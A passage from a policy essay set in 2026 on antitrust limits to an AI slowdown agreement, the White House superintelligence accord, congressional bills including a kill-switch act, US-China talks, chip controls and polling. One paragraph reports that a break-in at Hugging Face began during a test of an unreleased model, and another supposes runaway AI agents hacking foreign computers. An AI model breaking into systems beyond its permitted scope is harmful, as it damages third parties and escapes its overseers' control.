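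The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement at all. Musk and Hassabis both had reservations about Amodei's plan, and none of the public statements set a common pace. The plaintiffs also have to show that customers lost something, which is harder to show because the companies released several record-setting models in the two months after the suit. But Lehane disclosed that there were earlier talks, which gives the plaintiffs a reason to ask for records of them. Those records could contain more than the public statements.

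The plaintiffs filed the suit as a proposed class action, so the court would have to approve the class before they could represent other subscribers. The companies did not immediately respond to CBS News' request for comment.

Even a large damages award might not deter a company that feared a catastrophe. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less to ten million people for a year. They would lose $240 million, and tripled damages would be $720 million, which several of the world's richest companies could easily afford. An injunction could do more to prevent cooperation, and so could the fear of prison, since the government can prosecute executives who form a cartel.

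### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that it would protect Anthropic from competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it a case of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted outside evaluators, but this gives it a competitive advantage only if the government imposes the same burden on everyone else. Il Foglio compares this to the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. Il Foglio adds that in this case the same person plays both roles.

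The burden would be greatest for small companies. An audit that costs $10 million takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at one with $100 million. Townhall prefers product liability, because it grows with the harm a product does, and points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention it.

As a precedent for this kind of protection, Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a single new major carrier. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they are subject to. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request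 for an exemption a ruse and argue that the companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one.

Some critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. The Accenture contract seems the more serious problem, because an evaluator paid that much has an obvious reason not to upset its client.

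The critics' case is weaker against a slowdown that binds only the leaders, because smaller companies can continue at full speed and erode part of the leaders' advantage. Cartels often fail for this reason when newcomers can enter the market. The combination Ferguson described is therefore more worrying than either half, since an exemption would let the leaders slow down together and regulation could stop anyone else from overtaking them. Even a rule that applied only at the frontier would give the leaders some of this protection, because smaller companies could catch up but would find it harder to take the lead.

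### The case for allowing it

Many competition lawyers think that narrow safety cooperation is already legal. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

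In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about this. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought AI developers had shown that they wouldn't protect the public on their own, and wanted the government to regulate them directly.

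None of this makes it safe for companies to agree on a slower pace. Because of the engineers' case, one of the Chamber's experts doubted that agencies and courts may weigh lost competition against other benefits. That expert preferred guidance to an exemption, but the same doubt supports the best argument for an exemption, which is that if judges cannot weigh a catastrophe against slower product improvements, only Congress can. The ban on limiting output makes sense when more output mostly benefits buyers, but less so when faster production endangers people who aren't buying anything. A separate Lawfare article suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour for safety collaboration or copy the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

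David Sacks doesn't think the companies need such help. In the post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He argued that product liability and customers' demand for reliable AI already gave them selfish reasons to slow down. But he also suggested that they simply agree not to build superintelligence, the kind of agreement that could get them sued. Encouragement from officials wouldn't protect them. Oil companies once argued that government employees had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity.

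### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The clearest warning sign of a cartel would be companies exchanging information that safety doesn't require. AI companies don't need to know one another's prices, customers or sales plans to prevent a disaster. They may need to know whether a rival is keeping to a limit on training, but an outside evaluator could collect the details and report only whether each company complies. OpenAI's plan to publish commercially sensitive figures on its models' progress is more ambiguous, because the figures would inform both the public and competitors.

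Outside verification is necessary, but it doesn't settle whether a pacing agreement is a cartel, because cartels benefit from verification too. Cartels often break down because members cheat in secret. Economists use repeated games to explain the ones that last, and the same reasoning explains how pacing is possible. A threat to resume racing deters cheating much as the threat of a price war does in a cartel. It therefore matters who pays the evaluators, and whether they can report their findings to the government and the public without the companies' permission.

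Open entry would be another good sign. Any company that meets the safety standard should be able to join on the same terms, and companies whose AI poses little danger should be free to stay out. However, an agreement may need to penalize outsiders to be effective, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. If AI companies refused to deal with a reckless competitor, they could be sued for an illegal boycott, so a government would probably have to impose that kind of penalty.

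A safety agreement should also say what would end the slowdown. Holland & Knight describes capability checkpoints. For example, once a model becomes good enough at exploiting software flaws, it has to pass specified alignment tests before its developer can continue. After models pass the tests, there is no safety reason to keep waiting. Companies that kept finding new reasons to wait would look more like a cartel, particularly if they also raised prices and kept the money they saved on development instead of spending it on safety research.

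## What governments have said and done

American AI companies risk a lawsuit if they agree among themselves to slow down, but a government could order all of them to do so. Only governments can bind developers in both the United States and China. By early December 2026, the two countries had discussed AI several times, and the US government had temporarily held back some American models. Neither country had accepted a limit on its own progress in return for a limit on the other's.

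### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports his other objection, that China would gain an advantage.

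Trump has argued against slowing AI development both on the grounds that the danger is imaginary and on the grounds that China would carry on. It is hard to tell what would change his mind. If his only concern is China, he might accept a joint slowdown if inspectors could verify that China had stopped, but if he thinks the danger is imaginary, even reliable verification would not give him a reason to agree.

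His administration has still restricted individual models. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House was apparently worried that the wrong people might get access to the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. In June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The standoff ended when the administration lifted export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the aftermath.

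These acts were costly because they kept a leading American company's best products off the market. But they limited who could use a finished model and left Anthropic free to build the next one. They also didn't depend on anything China did. A government that wanted to win the race would have the same reason to keep its best hacking tools away from foreigners.

The administration also wants to see new models early. A June executive order asked companies to provide access to their models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. On 4 August, officials met the leading companies to settle how a voluntary review would work, but they kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

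### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from hacking other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

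Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has no penalties, no agency to supervise the companies, and no technical standards for the auditors to apply. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several executives who attended the meeting didn't sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

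The signatories also disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for later laws, so both readings are possible.

The US government had asked more of AI companies when AI was much weaker. By July 2024, 16 companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, which had also used a defence law to require developers of large models to report their safety measures, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025. Over these two years, the change of president affected American policy more than the growth in AI's capabilities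 did.

On 3 December, the administration and the six companies set a timetable. CNA (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January too.

The accord is more than a statement, because companies have to pay for the auditors. The extra cost is probably small for Anthropic, which had already let METR's researchers in. But the accord does little for trust between rivals, because the auditors report to each company's own board and a competitor learns what they found only if the company publishes it. The audits also don't limit how fast a company develops AI.

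### Bills before Congress

Senator Adam Schiff rejects self-policing by the AI industry because he sees a "collective action problem" across the industry worldwide, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares his MONITOR Act with two other broad proposals. Members of Congress have also put forward several narrower ones. None had become law by 4 December.

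| Proposal | What it would require | Power over the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | outside audits and incident reports, but no binding federal safety standards | the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | independent tests of advanced models | no release without federal approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for harm to third parties | the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
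| AI Kill Switch Act | a working means of shutting systems down, and incident reports within 15 days | the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | federal tracking of AI that develops its own successors | monitoring only |
| Planned Sanders–Casar bill | no development or deployment of superintelligence | a permanent ban |

The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the monitoring bill is a direct response to the AI employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The bill would give the government some of the tools the signatories asked for without slowing anyone down.

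The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense. It would let officials limit the growth of AI capabilities, or of the inputs that produce them, and in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Its weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. At the rate METR measured, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

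The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, might not have applied to that incident. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but the fine alone might not stop a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

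Any of these bills would probably need Trump's signature. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so it would need up to 31 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators. Of the three broad proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican support so far, from one backer.

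A federal law would free American companies from the fear that other American companies will overtake them, but not from the fear that Chinese companies will. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would have the government form coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded governments", expressly excluding China.

### Talks with China

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing earlier in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. After a second summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, Axios reported that month.

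The channel is a modest but useful step. If runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Even if the two governments are racing each other on AI, both benefit from being able to explain such an accident quickly. The direct line between Washington and Moscow served the same purpose during the Cold War.

Trump and President Xi Jinping talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice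 of America, November 2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The two countries had already put a narrower position in writing. In November 2024, both governments stated in their accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf. A promise about all military decisions would be much harder to check and would require them to give up more, since a fast automated weapon may beat one that waits for a human.

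### Rivalry over chips and models

The US and Chinese governments have acted against each other in ways that have done some harm to their own companies. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

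American officials who stress how much China relies on distilling American models weaken one argument for racing, that an American pause would hand China the lead. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). If that is right, a pause would also slow China, which would soon run out of better models to copy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors, in which case China could keep advancing alone.

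On 19 November, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips overseas (Morrison Foerster, November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That delay, which China would not have agreed to, would be far longer than the six weeks Anthropic announced.

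In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, Washington agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can offer technology to a laggard in return for restraint. Chips might be used this way, but the United States has mostly alternated between selling them and refusing to sell them.

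On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the controls would exempt anything already public, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft could therefore serve both safety and China's rivalry with the US, but it wouldn't slow development inside China.

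Overall, the actions that required sacrifices from governments are stronger evidence of competition than the talks are of cooperation. Chip controls could still make an American pause easier by lengthening the United States' lead, which would give it more time for safety work. But they also give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that any proposed slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

### What politicians stand to lose

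Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor, but note that leaders also play "nested games" at home, such as trying to win the next election. A slowdown that benefited the country over ten years could still hurt the leaders who would have to approve it.

Economic growth and share prices are the most immediate concern. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary pledges to sustain a boom that technology leaders say is driving the economy. A few companies also account for much of Americans' savings. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November amid a scandal, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, and Trump personally lobbied its board to bring him back. A president who announced a general slowdown might see a larger fall and would certainly get the blame.

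Military competition also gives leaders a reason not to slow AI. If a leader slows it and China then fields better weapons, the mistake is visible, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that the slowdown prevented.

Trump's conduct is easier to explain by disbelief than by indifference to dangers that will arrive after he leaves office. Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet covered a period well inside Trump's term, so even a selfish president who believed it would have good reason to act. Trump may not believe the warning, or may believe it only about hacking, where his administration did step in.

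### What the polls show

Roussel and colleagues cite polls as evidence that fear of AI is rising. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause humanity's extinction. About 60% supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. In polling published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

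These figures come from different questions, each asked once, so they show that people were worried but not that worry was growing. Repeated questions are better evidence of a trend. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025). Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025, and Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers (Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025)). However, the question measures concern about AI in daily life, which people can feel without fearing a catastrophe.

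Opinion on the speed of AI development may hardly have changed. The earliest poll in the table comes from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, and the next from YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, ran the third.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
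| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,001 Americans | slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | US adults | is the pace of AI development too fast, about right or too slow? | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | the same choice | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The drop between the two 2026 polls may come from differences in how the pollsters recruit people, not from a change in opinion. Either way, a large majority wanted slower AI development in 2023 and it sped up for the next three years, which shows that public worry doesn't always change policy.

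One reason is that many voters want two things that conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, most of whom wanted AI to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. Politicians can cite whichever wish supports their position. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when 1,001 registered voters were asked to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China.

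Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A 2026 Pew survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI (University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*). In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so neither could count on winning votes with it.

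The midterm elections may have changed that calculation. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question combined two very different complaints. A politician could satisfy voters angry about a nearby data centre by moving it elsewhere, which would do nothing about the danger of losing control of AI. The stronger bills appeared within weeks of the election, but the summer's break-ins had also given their sponsors a reason to act.

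### Joint action by other countries

Governments outside the rivalry were more willing to meet than to make commitments. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Six months later in Seoul, the European Union and about ten countries agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

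In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and members of the wider network later ran joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents. But sharing test methods requires little of a government, and the network has no power to stop a release. The American commitment also weakened. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, and that June the Trump administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

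The strongest joint measure so far is the European Union's AI Act, which binds 27 countries. Since August 2025, developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Act doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. It was easier for Europe to adopt than it would be for the United States, because most of the companies that bear the cost are based outside Europe.

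Middle powers could have more influence through the supply of chips. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. In 2023, both countries restricted exports of this equipment to China, in line with American policy. More recently, a group of governments signed a declaration on trusted cooperation in minerals, energy and chip manufacturing (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). It is meant to secure the supplies that AI development needs, which will tend to speed up that development.
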